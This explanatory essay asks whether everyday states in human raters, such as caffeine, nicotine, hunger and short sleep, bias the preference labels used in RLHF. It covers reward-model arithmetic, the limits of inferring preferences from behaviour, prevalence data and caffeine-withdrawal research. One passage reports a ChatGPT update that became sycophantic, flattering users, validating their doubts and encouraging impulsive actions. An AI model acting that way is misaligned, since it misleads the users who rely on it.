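# Caffeine, nicotine, hunger and tiredness in people who give feedback to AI, and where to draw the exclusion line

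## Why would a feedback giver's bodily state matter?

Developers teach chatbots and other AI systems what people want partly by collecting human judgments. A person reads two outputs and marks the better one, and training then pushes the system toward outputs like the ones people marked. These people also drink coffee, smoke, skip meals and sleep badly. If caffeine, nicotine, hunger or tiredness affects what a person marks, it may also affect what the system learns, and someone has to decide which conditions are bad enough to justify discarding the judgment.

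*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates how answers can differ in style with two replies to a chatbot user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One bluntly tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The other acknowledges the stress before offering much the same advice. Suppose one person prefers the warm answer on Monday after a coffee, the blunt answer on Tuesday after missing lunch, and the warm answer again on Wednesday evening after four drinks. The warm answer wins two to one if all three judgments count, ties if Wednesday's is dropped, and wins two to none if Tuesday's is dropped. Most people would probably drop the judgment made after four drinks and keep the one made after coffee, even though the two agree. It is less clear what they would do about the missed lunch, or what reason they would give for treating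 the three cases differently.

A feedback giver is anyone whose judgments or choices teach an AI system what people want, whether a paid annotator or an ordinary user. An everyday state is a common, legal and usually mild condition that affects the mind, such as having had caffeine or nicotine, being hungry or being short of sleep. The exclusion line is the point beyond which a person's state means their judgments should not be used.

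### From a choice to a reward

The best-known method of learning from such judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert describes in three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they collect many preference labels, each recording which of two outputs a person judged better. They use these labels to train a reward model, which predicts, as a single number, how highly people would rate an output. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its outputs score well with the reward model.

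Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. If r(y) is the reward of output y, the probability that a person prefers y to y′ is

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any difference in reward into a probability between 0 and 1. If the warm answer has a reward of 1.2 and the blunt answer 0.2, the difference is 1 and the probability is about 0.73, so roughly 73 comparisons in 100 should favour the warm answer. Training works in reverse. If 73 labels in 100 favour the warm answer, the reward model moves toward a difference of 1. Only the difference matters, since adding ten points to both rewards doesn't change the probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model as a proxy trained from comparisons. The reward reflects whatever feedback givers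 based their choices on, so if hungry people choose answers for their brevity, the model learns to reward brevity.

The formula has no term for the judge's state. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) adds one. The reward of each output then depends on the judge's state, and the reward model fits the average of the resulting probabilities. If a person's reward gap between the warm and blunt answers is 1 after coffee and −0.5 after a missed lunch, the probabilities of preferring the warm answer are 0.73 and 0.38. When half the labels come from each state, the average is about 0.55 and the reward model learns a gap of about 0.22, which doesn't match the person's gap in either state.

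This is a hypothesis about how labels could go wrong, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report no measured effect. They also write about raters under sustained stress, which is more severe than missing a meal. The hypothesis would be hard to check with existing datasets, which rarely include any direct measure of the rater's state. They usually contain the prompt, the answers and the choice, often a timestamp and sometimes a rater ID.

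A feedback giver's bodily state matters more for some tasks than for others. Lambert describes RLHF as one part of a larger training process, which also includes reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Preference data mostly shape style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. If an exhausted person marks a wrong sum as right, a check can catch the mistake. No such check exists for whether a reply to a panicking user should be blunt or warm, so the human judgment is most of the evidence.

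### Noise and bias

The state shift, δ, is how much the judge's state changes the probability of a given judgment. Measuring it requires a baseline state that is treated as undistorted. If a person prefers the warm answer with probability 0.73 at baseline and 0.63 when hungry, δ is −0.10.

A shift in people's judgments does lasting harm when it is a bias, meaning an error in one direction, because noise, or random error, averages out over many judgments. If hunger moves half of all feedback givers toward the warm answer and the other half equally far toward the blunt one, the average stays the same and more labels will reveal it. But if hunger moves everyone slightly toward the blunt answer, collecting more labels won't correct the error. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give an example in which a probability of 0.50 becomes 0.53, which is enough to create a reward gap of about 0.12 between two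 answers that people like equally. With 100 labels, the random error in the measured proportion is about 0.05, large enough to hide this shift. With 10,000 labels, the random error falls to about 0.005, so the reward model learns a figure close to 0.53 instead of 0.50.

Fatigue may have an intermediate effect. When a tired person guesses on some comparisons, every probability moves toward one half. This narrows the gaps between rewards but doesn't change their order.

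In at least one public case, a bias in ordinary users' feedback seems to have affected a deployed system. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a ChatGPT update that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI judged that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses and had likely amplified the problem, and it withdrew the update within days. The update also included several other changes, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed, and the preference for agreeable responses had no known link to anyone's bodily state. The case is still relevant because many users shared the preference, so it did not cancel out across a very large number of raters.

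Noise and bias are both kinds of error, but the arithmetic so far shows only a difference between two states. It uses one of them as the baseline without justification.

### Why behaviour alone does not identify the distorting state

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that, without further assumptions, even a careful observer cannot work out from a person's choices which state distorts them. They split behaviour into a reward, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns the reward into action and includes all of the person's rationality, biases and lapses. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour. Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner connects the two. They prove it by choosing a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed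 behaviour.

Suppose a person orders dessert whenever they have missed lunch and declines it whenever they have eaten. Let dessert be worth +1 if it is good for the person by their own standards and −1 if it is bad, and let declining be worth 0.

| Reading | Dessert when fed | Dessert when hungry | How the person chooses | What a helpful waiter would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values dessert when hungry | −1 | +1 | Well in both states | Offer it to the hungry person only |
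| Errs when hungry | −1 | −1 | Well when fed, badly when hungry | Never offer it |
| Errs when fed | +1 | +1 | Badly when fed, well when hungry | Always offer it |
| Errs always | +1 | −1 | Badly in both states | Offer it to the fed person only |

All four readings predict the same orders at every meal, but each calls for a different kind of help. "Errs when fed" is plausible for someone who loves dessert and whose worry about weight overrides that only on a full stomach. *Defining the ways human values are messy* (Armstrong, 2018) gives enjoying food and wanting to get thin as an example of values that contradict each other within one person.

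Economists face a version of this problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews results showing that, without further assumptions, a person's choices do not determine their rewards, beliefs and weighting of the future all at once. The hungry diner may have the same wants as usual but care less about the future.

Watching more meals would not settle what the person prefers. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves more generally that if two possible worlds produce the same record of behaviour but differ in what the person prefers, any procedure that uses only the record will be wrong at least half the time in one of those worlds, however long the record is.

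Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out perverse ones such as "errs always". They measure the simplicity of a reward and planner by the length of the shortest computer program that describes them. "Errs always" is "values dessert when hungry" with the signs reversed on both the reward and the planner, which adds almost nothing to the program's length. The same goes for "errs when fed" and "errs when hungry". The shortest explanations tend to be empty ones, for instance that the person wants nothing and just behaves this way, or that at each moment the person wants whatever they then do. A realistic account is longer because it has to specify how strongly hunger distorts which choices.

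This last claim is a conjecture that Armstrong and Mindermann argue for but do not prove. Their results also assume a "reasonable" programming language, since one can always contrive a language in which a favoured explanation is short. The argument about reversed signs does not depend on the conjecture, and it is enough to show the problem with dessert.

Two ways out seem more promising. One is to watch how people learn. A commenter under *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an essay that makes the same argument informally, imagines a small child who must choose repeatedly between a cupcake and a cricket. If the child reliably takes the cupcake by the fiftieth trial, the child presumably prefers it. This inference is sensible, but it depends on the assumption that people drift toward what they want. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues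 (2026) worked out what an observer can infer under different versions of that assumption. An observer who assumes only that the learner's average shortfall from the best choice vanishes over time can identify the best action, but cannot reliably recover how much the learner values each option. With a stricter assumption about how the learner makes mistakes, the observer can recover those values.

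The other option is to ask the person. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* allows that a direct and reliable declaration can separate the possible worlds. But people mislead others and themselves about what they want, so their declarations may not be reliable. Bodily states add another complication. The hungry diner may insist that the dessert is worth it, then say an hour later that they regret ordering it, and choosing which statement to believe already means choosing which state to trust.

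### The assumption that makes drunkenness look easy

Armstrong and Mindermann call what is missing a normative assumption, meaning a judgment about which behaviour reflects a person's values. Observing the behaviour cannot supply that judgment. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. An experiment can show that hungry people choose differently, but saying that hunger distorts their judgment requires a normative assumption.

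People take that step constantly, and they often agree. The essay *Normative assumptions* points out that nobody is shocked when a person prefers cereal to curry in the morning and curry to cereal at lunch, because people count time and appetite as good reasons for a preference to change. But almost everyone agrees that a person errs if a random number they just heard changes what they will pay for chocolates. The essay concludes that rationality is largely a theory about what should not matter. On this view, whether hunger should matter depends on the judgment. Appetite is a fair reason to want dessert, but it looks like a poor reason to prefer one explanation of a rental contract to another. The panicking user is a harder case, because irritability might distort a person's taste for warmth or might simply make them notice padding.

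Drunkenness seems to be an easy case because nearly everyone agrees that people are less rational when drunk. In a comment under the post *Resolving human values completely and adequately*, Armstrong cites this agreement as a reason to hope that shared assumptions exist, but adds that drink can also suppress other irrationalities, such as social phobia.

*Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes a simple agent that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then presses another. The switch may have overridden what the agent wanted, released it from a constraint, or changed what it wants. Four drinks could do any of these to a person who now prefers the warm answer. A shy person who usually marks down warmth out of embarrassment might give their better judgment after drinking. Most people would still discard that judgment, which seems reasonable as a policy, given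 how much else four drinks impair. But they are confident in discarding it because people generally agree about drunkenness, and it is harder to assume such strong agreement about coffee or a missed lunch.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

Much of the difficulty comes from treating three questions as one: whether a state changes judgment, whether the change matters to what a system learns, and whether the change is an error. Experiments can answer the first by comparing people's judgments in and out of the state. The second can be answered by measurement and arithmetic, because it depends on the size and direction of the shift and how many feedback givers share it. The third requires a normative assumption, and it remains open whether any general principle could supply one.

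Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Lost sleep could make people much less consistent but have little effect on the ranking a reward model learns if the errors are random. A mild shift in judgment could have a larger effect if it moves a large workforce in the same direction. A large, shared shift could also be an improvement. If coffee helps people notice factual mistakes, the judgments made without it are the ones to worry about. For someone who drinks coffee every day, it is unclear whether the baseline is a morning with coffee or without it.

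## How many feedback givers are in an everyday altered state?

Most feedback givers are probably in an everyday altered state, mainly because of caffeine. About 90% of American adults consume caffeine on any given day, according to *Caffeine and Caffeine Metabolites* (2026), a report from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Nearly one American adult in five uses a tobacco or nicotine product, and three in ten average less than seven hours of sleep a night. These figures describe whole populations, which may differ from the people who judge AI outputs. They also count people, but a developer would want to know how many judgments people make in each state.

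### Caffeine

Rates differ a good deal between countries. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beverage-based caffeine intake and high consumption trends among Korean adults, 2016–2024*, found that 64.5% of 48,991 adults in a national survey reported having a caffeinated drink in the previous 24 hours. In Iran, 95% of the 1,228 participants in *Estimate the prevalence of daily caffeine consumption, caffeine use disorder, caffeine withdrawal* had consumed caffeine the day before, mostly in tea. Fallata, Alhumaidan and colleagues (2025), in *Caffeine consumption and exposure in Saudi Arabia*, cite a worldwide estimate of about 80%. Companies hire many annotators in India, Kenya and the Philippines, and the gap between Korea and Iran suggests that the American rate may not apply there.

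Estimates also differ within one country, depending on how researchers ask. *An update on beverage consumption patterns and caffeine intakes* reports that 69% of Americans aged two and over had a caffeinated drink on the day of a 2022 survey. Mitchell, Knight and colleagues (2014), in *Beverage caffeine intakes in the U.S*, got 85% from an earlier survey that used seven-day diaries. A fall in caffeine use probably doesn't explain the lower figure, since the newer study concludes that intake rose. A week-long diary gives occasional drinkers more chances to record something, which may explain part of the difference. Both surveys included children and counted only drinks, so it isn't surprising that their figures are below the CDC's figure for adults.

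The way a survey is done can greatly change how many people report having energy drinks. *Beverage Consumption Patterns among U.S. Adolescents and Adults* (Bi, Davis and colleagues, 2023) compared two surveys of Americans aged 13 to 64. In the federal survey of 2017–2018, trained interviewers asked 4,436 people about everything they had eaten and drunk the day before, and 3.5% reported an energy drink. In an online survey for the American Beverage Association in 2021, 20,553 people chose from pictures of 13 kinds of drink, and 20.1% reported one. The gap was much smaller for coffee, which 54.5% reported online and 47.4% reported in the interviews.

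Bi and colleagues suggest possible reasons including the pandemic, new products and the design of the questionnaires, but their comparison can't separate them. The online survey also produced much higher rates for sports drinks (19.7% against 4.7%), flavoured water (15.5% against 2.2%) and plain milk (23.8% against 10.0%). It seems unlikely that Americans took up all of these within four years. More likely, people tick more drinks when they see a list, either because it reminds them of what they drank or because they click carelessly. The online respondents were volunteers from a market research panel who earned loyalty points, so they may resemble paid online annotators more closely than the interviewees do. A developer who screened annotators with a similar tick-box form could expect high counts too, and couldn't be sure how many of the ticks were accurate.

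### Having had caffeine today and being under its influence now

Someone who drinks a coffee at eight in the morning may have little caffeine left by evening. The amount in the blood peaks about half an hour after a drink, according to the CDC, and then falls. Temple, Bernard and colleagues (2017), in *The Safety of Ingested Caffeine*, give a half-life of three to seven hours in adults, meaning that the body takes that long to clear half of what remains. If D is the dose and h the half-life in hours, the amount left after t hours is roughly

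D × 2^(−t/h).

If two people each drink a coffee with 100 mg of caffeine at 8 a.m., the one whose caffeine half-life is seven hours still has 50 mg in their body at 3 p.m., while the one whose half-life is three hours has about 20 mg. Other substances widen the range. Temple and colleagues report that smoking doubles the rate at which the body clears caffeine and that oral contraceptives roughly double the half-life. A half-life of five hours would therefore fall to about two and a half hours with smoking and rise to about ten with oral contraceptives. At 4 p.m., the smoker would have about 11 mg left and the person on oral contraceptives about 57 mg. Asking annotators when they last had a coffee would therefore give only a rough idea of their state.

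Suppose that being under the influence of caffeine means having at least 50 mg of it in the body. This threshold is arbitrary, because caffeine's effects don't begin or end at a fixed amount. One 100 mg coffee keeps a person above it for one half-life, or three to seven hours of a 16-hour waking day. If 90% of adults had one such coffee a day and no other caffeine, between 17% and 39% of adults would be over the threshold at a randomly chosen waking moment.

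Most people who have caffeine have more than that. *An update on beverage consumption patterns and caffeine intakes* gives an average of 210 mg a day among American consumers. Someone who drinks that amount in two equal cups, at 8 a.m. and 1 p.m., has more than 50 mg in their body until after 9 p.m., assuming a half-life of five hours. On that pattern, about 75% of adults would be over the threshold at a given waking moment. So "most" is fair for people with ordinary American habits, but not for people who have only a small coffee at breakfast. People below the threshold aren't necessarily at baseline either, since regular drinkers may start to feel withdrawal once their caffeine has worn off.

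### Nicotine

Smoking is much less common than caffeine use. *US adult cigarette smoking rate hits another all time low* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) reports preliminary CDC results for 2025, based on a survey of more than 24,200 adults. About 9% smoked cigarettes and 7% used e-cigarettes. Adding these percentages would count people who use both twice and miss users of other products. *Tobacco Product Use among U.S. Adults* (Agaku, 2026) gives a combined figure from the 2024 round of the same survey, in which 18.8% of adults used at least one tobacco product. Cigarettes were used by 9.9%, e-cigarettes by 7.0%, cigars by 3.7% and smokeless tobacco, which included nicotine pouches, by 2.6%.

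The 18.8% is an upper estimate of how many people have nicotine in their bodies on a typical day, because it includes people who say they use a product "some days". CRST and CAsToR's *Ever and Current Commercial Tobacco and Nicotine Product Use*, a brief from two tobacco research groups, notes that some of them haven't used it in the past 30 days. Agaku found that 74.1% of cigarette smokers, or about 7% of all adults, smoked every day and averaged 21 packs a month. At 20 cigarettes to a pack, that is 14 a day, or one about every 70 minutes of waking time. For these people, there is little practical difference between using nicotine daily and being under its influence at work.

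A young workforce would include many more vapers than the adult average suggests. Gromov (2026), in *New Date Briefs from CDC Foundation*, reports that about one in six Americans aged 18 to 28 surveyed in late 2025 had vaped in the past 30 days. CRST and CAsToR put current e-cigarette use at 1.7% among people aged 55 and over. Estimates also vary by survey. Varkiani (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 10.1% of people aged 12 and over currently vaped nicotine, compared with the CDC's 7% of adults.

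Nicotine pouches, which users tuck under the lip, are still fairly rare. *What are the characteristics of people who use nicotine pouches* found that 2.9% of 2,967 British adults were using them in 2024. *Emerging tobacco use patterns in the United States* (Soulakova and Crockett, 2026) found 537 current users among 107,281 American adults surveyed in 2022–2023, about 0.5% before weighting. More recent data from young Americans show use rising. Pouches produce no smoke and need no break outside, so a supervisor would find it especially hard to enforce a nicotine rule against people who use them.

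### Short sleep and hunger

The CDC recommends that adults sleep at least seven hours a night. *Short Sleep Duration and Sleep Difficulties Among Adults* (National Center for Health Statistics, 2026) reports that 30.5% of US adults averaged less than that in 2024. America's Health Rankings gives 35.5% for 2022, based on a different federal survey.

In both surveys, people reported their average sleep, which is weak evidence of how they slept the night before a particular judgment. An exclusion rule based on average hours would miss some exhausted people, such as someone who averages eight hours but was up until dawn with a baby. It would also exclude some alert people, since a person who averages six and a half hours may feel perfectly well. Tsai (2026), in *New Data on How Americans Sleep*, reports that more than half of adults usually wake up well rested.

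Hunger is even harder to count. A good survey of skipped meals would give only a partial answer, because people who eat three meals a day are still hungry for part of it. The share of hungry annotators probably depends more on whether they work just before or just after lunch than on how many of them skip breakfast. A reasonable guess is that roughly one in four is hungry at a given moment.

### What online workers report about themselves

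The most direct evidence comes from *Measuring the Prevalence of Problematic Respondent Behaviors* (Necka, Cacioppo and colleagues, 2016). They analysed survey answers from 848 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (a website where people do small tasks for pay), 84 participants in laboratory studies at the University of Chicago, and 98 members of the Chicago public who took part in studies.

Necka and colleagues randomly assigned each person to answer the questionnaire about either themselves or the average participant. They asked what percentage of the time spent on studies that person was in various conditions, such as sleepy or under the influence of alcohol or other drugs. The researchers expected people to understate their own bad habits if they feared losing paid work, and hoped they would be more candid when guessing about others.

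| Average share of study time | Online workers | Campus participants | Community participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleepy, own estimate | 12.2% | 32.0% | 11.2% |
| Sleepy, estimate for others | 26.3% | 41.0% | 21.9% |
| Alcohol or other drugs, own estimate | 3.8% | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| Alcohol or other drugs, estimate for others | 12.7% | 4.4% | 13.1% |

The questions were about time, so the answers are closer to what a developer needs than population rates are. If every worker did the same amount at a steady pace, workers' estimates about themselves would imply that about 122 of every 1,000 responses came from sleepy workers and 38 from workers who had taken alcohol or another drug. Datasets collected this way therefore probably already contain some judgments of the kind most people would discard.

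It is unclear which set of estimates to believe. The online workers needed at least 1,000 completed tasks and a 95% approval rating, so they may have been more careful than the "average" worker they were asked to imagine. If so, their guesses about others could be accurate even if they didn't understate their own behaviour. The scoring also lowers the figures by up to ten percentage points, because people answered in ranges such as 21–30% and the researchers recorded the bottom of each range.

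A minority of online workers accounted for most of the reported time spent drinking or using drugs. Anyone who chose a range above 0–10% received a score of at least 11%, so an average of 3.8% means that at least about two thirds of them chose the lowest range. Sleepiness was more widespread, and campus participants, who came into a laboratory and were 21 on average, reported far more of it than online workers did.

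Necka and colleagues found no significant link between the time people spent on the platform or in studies and the share of that time they spent sleepy. This is weak reassurance about professional annotators, because the online workers answered the survey in 2014, all lived in the United States, and were describing work on behavioural studies. A person comparing chatbot replies on a night shift could well be more tired. The survey also doesn't measure caffeine or nicotine use, since few people would think of coffee when asked about "alcohol or other drugs".

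### Who would be left

Suppose a developer excluded everyone in any of the four everyday states. Start with 1,000 people and round, illustrative rates: 80% have had caffeine, 20% use nicotine, 35% are short of sleep and 25% are hungry. If the states are independent, so that having one makes a person neither more nor less likely to have another, the share left is

0.20 × 0.80 × 0.65 × 0.75 = 0.078.

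The caffeine rule leaves 200 people, the nicotine rule reduces them to 160, the sleep rule to 104 and the hunger rule to 78.

At American survey rates of 90% for caffeine, 18.8% for nicotine and 30.5% for short sleep, 56 of 1,000 people remain before any hunger rule, and 42 remain if a quarter of those are hungry. Caffeine has by far the largest effect, so the result depends heavily on how the developer defines caffeine use. The table varies only the caffeine rate and keeps the American rates for nicotine and short sleep and the one-quarter guess for hunger.

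| Caffeine rule | Share excluded by it | People left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any caffeine that day, at the Iranian rate | 95% | 21 |
| Any caffeine that day, at the American adult rate | 90% | 42 |
| Any caffeinated drink that day, at the Korean rate | 64.5% | 150 |
| At least 50 mg in the body now, two cups a day | 75% | 106 |
| At least 50 mg in the body now, one cup a day and fast clearance | 17% | 351 |

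The states are not independent. Temple and colleagues note that smokers consume more caffeine, possibly because they clear it faster, and the CDC cites controlled studies in which caffeine cut sleep by about 45 minutes a night. The nicotine and sleep rules therefore mostly remove people whom the caffeine rule has already removed, so more than 42 people would probably remain at the American rates. The number can't exceed 100, because only 100 people in 1,000 pass the caffeine rule.

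The people left after exclusions would differ from everyone else in ways that have nothing to do with the quality of their judgment. Going by Agaku's figures, a nicotine rule alone would keep 92% of Americans with a graduate education but only 57% of those whose highest qualification is the GED, an exam taken in place of finishing high school. It would keep about 90% of people who work in education and 71% of those in construction and manufacturing. It would also remove a larger share of people with disabilities than of people without, and a larger share of poor people than of rich people.

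A caffeine rule may have the opposite effect. In the Korean data, it would keep nearly half of people in their twenties and 45% of those aged 65 or over, but only 29% of those aged 45 to 64. It would keep about 44% of people without a job and about 30% of those with one. Caffeine users were also more likely to have been to college. A developer looking for experienced lawyers or doctors to judge technical answers would lose a larger share of them than of the general public. The Korean and American patterns come from different populations, so it is uncertain how far the two rules would offset each other in a single workforce.

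The exclusions would also change the religious mix of feedback givers. Latter-day Saints who follow their church's health code avoid coffee, tea and tobacco, so they would be heavily overrepresented among the Americans who remained. Muslims fasting during Ramadan go without coffee, cigarettes and food during daylight, so by mid-afternoon many would be excluded for hunger despite meeting the caffeine and nicotine rules.

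Some people avoid caffeine because of their health. Medical bodies advise pregnant women to limit it, and the CDC cites experiments in which about half of people with panic disorder had a panic attack after taking caffeine, while none did after a placebo. People prone to panic are therefore probably more common among abstainers than in the general population. They may well have strong views on whether a chatbot should be warm or blunt with a user who is panicking about a presentation, and excluding all caffeine users would give those views extra weight.

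## Does caffeine change judgments, and what happens when it is withheld?

Regular caffeine drinkers seem to judge worse without it, at least on the day they stop, which weakens the case for a rule against caffeine. They become slower and sleepier, and by the afternoon they also make more mistakes. Researchers know much less about whether caffeine changes what people like, buy or believe, though such changes would matter more for preference labels than speed does.

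### How caffeine works and what stopping feels like

Adenosine, a chemical that quiets the brain, attaches to receptors on nerve cells and reduces the release of other signalling chemicals, including dopamine and noradrenaline. Caffeine competes with adenosine for two kinds of receptor, A1 and A2A (Pitsikas, Nguyen and Blokland, 2026, *Should Coffee Consumers Not Have Their Habitual Morning Coffee Before Testing*). Caffeine occupies the receptors without activating them, so adenosine has less effect and the nerve cells become more active.

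People who often use caffeine develop tolerance, and the same cup of coffee has less effect as the brain's adenosine system adjusts to oppose the blockage. The adjustment outlasts the caffeine, so a regular drinker who skips coffee ends up sleepier than someone who never drinks it. In *Faster but not smarter* (Rogers, Heatherley and colleagues, 2013), regular consumers seemed fully tolerant to caffeine's effects on sleepiness and anxiety, but caffeine still made their fingers move faster.

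Withdrawal usually begins within 12 hours of the last dose and peaks after 20 to 51 hours. Pitsikas and colleagues list headache, tiredness, low energy, irritability and difficulty concentrating among its symptoms. *Beyond Ergogenic Effects*, a 2026 review of research on athletes, describes a study in which 11 of 12 cyclists and triathletes reported at least one symptom. Nine had headaches, eight felt fatigued and five had less focus or motivation. In another study, all six participants, heavy caffeine users, had symptoms that lasted two to four days. Both samples were tiny and neither study used a validated questionnaire, but the symptoms are typical of caffeine withdrawal.

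Expectation probably accounts for some of the discomfort of withdrawal. *Caffeine as a context-dependent metabolic, perceptual, and recovery modulator in exercise*, another 2026 review, notes that decaffeinated coffee can ease withdrawal symptoms when people believe it contains caffeine. An annotator whose employer had banned coffee would know they had gone without caffeine, so they could feel worse both from the lack of it and from expecting to feel bad.

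### Does caffeine improve performance or only relieve withdrawal?

In a typical caffeine experiment, volunteers go without caffeine overnight, then receive either caffeine or a placebo. If the caffeine group does better, caffeine may have improved their performance, or, if the volunteers are regular users, withdrawal may have worsened the placebo group's. James and Rogers argued in 2005 that the second explanation, which they called withdrawal reversal, was more plausible.

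An experiment from 1969 had already suggested this. Goldstein and colleagues, whose work Rogers and colleagues describe, gave caffeine or placebo to 38 women who drank at least five cups of coffee a day and 18 who drank none. After a night without caffeine, the coffee drinkers felt less alert than the non-drinkers. A 300 mg dose of caffeine raised their alertness only to the level the non-drinkers reported on placebo, and caffeine barely changed how alert the non-drinkers felt.

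Smith and colleagues disputed this account, as did Haskell and colleagues. If withdrawal impairs regular consumers, they should start the morning worse off than non-consumers, but neither team found such a difference. Smith and colleagues also found that caffeine increased alertness even in people who normally had little or none.

Rogers and colleagues then ran a much larger experiment, with 369 adults. The 212 regular consumers had at least 40 mg of caffeine a day and averaged 235 mg. The other 157 had less than 40 mg and averaged about 10 mg. Everyone stopped having caffeine at 7 p.m. the day before, and the researchers checked their saliva for it. A random half of each group then took capsules containing 100 mg of caffeine at 11:15 a.m. and 150 mg at 12:45 p.m., while the rest took placebos. Neither the participants nor the staff knew who had taken caffeine. In one of the afternoon tests,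 people pressed a key as soon as a star appeared on a screen.

| Average reaction time | Placebo | Caffeine |
|---|---|---|
| Regular consumers | 485 ms | 417 ms |
| Low consumers | 437 ms | 420 ms |

Caffeine made regular consumers 68 ms faster and low consumers 17 ms faster. Rogers and colleagues treat the 17 ms as a direct effect on movement, because caffeine also sped up key tapping by about the same amount in both groups. Subtracting it leaves about 51 ms of slowing due to withdrawal. That is a large effect, nearly as big as the standard deviation of 58 ms among low consumers on placebo.

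The results for errors support withdrawal reversal more directly, because errors depend less on finger speed. Caffeine reduced regular consumers' mistakes in remembering digits and telling two letters apart, but only to about the level of low consumers on placebo. It did not reduce low consumers' mistakes. It made them feel less sleepy but more anxious and jittery, and these effects seem to have cancelled out.

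Rogers and colleagues also reply to their critics that some "non-consumers" in the study by Haskell and colleagues may have used caffeine regularly enough to be in mild withdrawal, which would hide the difference that the critics failed to find. Those non-consumers averaged 0.36 micrograms of caffeine per millilitre of saliva before the experiment, about 19 times the average among low consumers in the study by Rogers and colleagues. This explanation is plausible, but 42% of those low consumers also had traces of caffeine or its main breakdown product in their saliva, so they hadn't all avoided caffeine either.

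The dispute isn't fully settled. Haskell and colleagues found that 75 mg of caffeine reduced mental fatigue in low consumers, although 150 mg did not, and Rogers and colleagues accept that small doses may bring a net benefit. Withdrawal probably explains much of the apparent improvement in regular users, while people who take a little caffeine occasionally probably get some real benefit. Both sides agree that regular users perform at least as well after caffeine as when they have just gone without it, so neither side's evidence gives a developer a reason to keep regular users from their usual coffee.

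### A morning without coffee

Pitsikas and colleagues tested a situation closer to an annotator's ordinary morning. They recruited 30 students at Maastricht University who drank at least two cups of coffee a day, including one in the morning. Each took the same tests twice, a week apart, once after their usual coffee and once after having none since 6 p.m. the day before. The researchers also tested, once each, 24 students who drank at most one cup a day and didn't usually have it in the morning.

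| Test | Regular drinkers, after coffee | Regular drinkers, no coffee | Non-regular drinkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple reaction time | 103 ms | 116 ms | 123 ms |
| Choice reaction time | 168 ms | 195 ms | 134 ms |
| Choice with the buttons reversed | 181 ms | 208 ms | 162 ms |
| Words recalled after 20 minutes, out of 30 | 19.8 | 19.4 | 20.1 |
| Accuracy on a hard working-memory task | 82.8% | 82.7% | 85.4% |

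Going without coffee slowed regular drinkers' reactions overall, and by about 27 ms on the choice test, in which people pressed the button below whichever of two lights came on. The researchers detected no effect on memory or executive function (the control of attention and impulses). They measured executive function with the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word such as "red" printed in blue.

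Withdrawal doesn't explain the whole pattern. Even after coffee, regular drinkers averaged 34 ms slower than non-regular drinkers on the choice test, although they were faster on the simple one. The 34 ms gap was not statistically clear and may be chance, especially since a technical fault erased two non-regular drinkers' reaction-time results. Practice is unlikely to explain the gap, because the regular drinkers took the tests twice, which should have helped them. Regular drinkers may differ from other people in ways unrelated to whether they had coffee that morning.

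The study has other weaknesses. There was no placebo, so everyone knew whether they'd had coffee, and the recruitment advertisement asked regular drinkers, "Do you need coffee in the morning?" People who answer yes may well expect to do badly without it. The researchers also didn't test anyone's saliva for caffeine or screen for tea and energy drinks. They planned a sample large enough to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could easily have missed a small one.

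They also tested people about 14 hours after their last coffee, before withdrawal usually peaks, which may be why they found no effect on memory. Rogers and colleagues also found no clear difference in memory between regular and low consumers at 10:30 a.m., but by the afternoon regular consumers on placebo were making more memory errors than the other groups. So an annotator who misses a morning coffee may be close to normal at ten o'clock but noticeably worse by three.

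A delay of 27 ms would make no difference to someone who spends a minute comparing two answers. The morning difference in accuracy was small too. In the letter test used by Rogers and colleagues, regular consumers made 9.9 errors in 384 trials before treatment and low consumers made 8.2, a gap of less than half a percentage point. It is more concerning that, in the afternoon, regular consumers on placebo slowed down as the star test went on, while the other groups kept a steady pace. A long annotation shift is more tedious than a few minutes of watching for stars, so the decline could be larger there.

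The rest of the caffeine literature is less useful than its size suggests, because many reported effects of caffeine may partly be relief from withdrawal that the experiments caused. *The Caffeinated Brain Part 1* (Chmiel, Malinowska and Kurpas, 2026) reviewed 63 controlled experiments on how caffeine affects the brain's electrical response to events. Many required participants to go without caffeine for 4 to 12 hours, and others for 12 to 24, which is long enough for regular users to enter withdrawal. The review found that the experiments controlled for withdrawal inconsistently, and it cites only two studies as designed around withdrawal.

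### Why a regular user has no drug-free baseline that day

Withdrawal can begin before the caffeine is gone. Twelve hours after a dose, about 19% of the caffeine remains if its half-life is five hours, and about 30% if it is seven. Many regular users are already in withdrawal by then, so there may be no time of day when the caffeine has cleared but withdrawal hasn't begun.

Rogers and colleagues took saliva samples late in the morning, after participants had gone a night without caffeine. Regular consumers still had about 15 times as much caffeine in their saliva as low consumers, yet they had already reacted more slowly and made more errors. An exclusion rule based on a saliva test would have excluded them as too caffeinated, although their main problem was a lack of caffeine.

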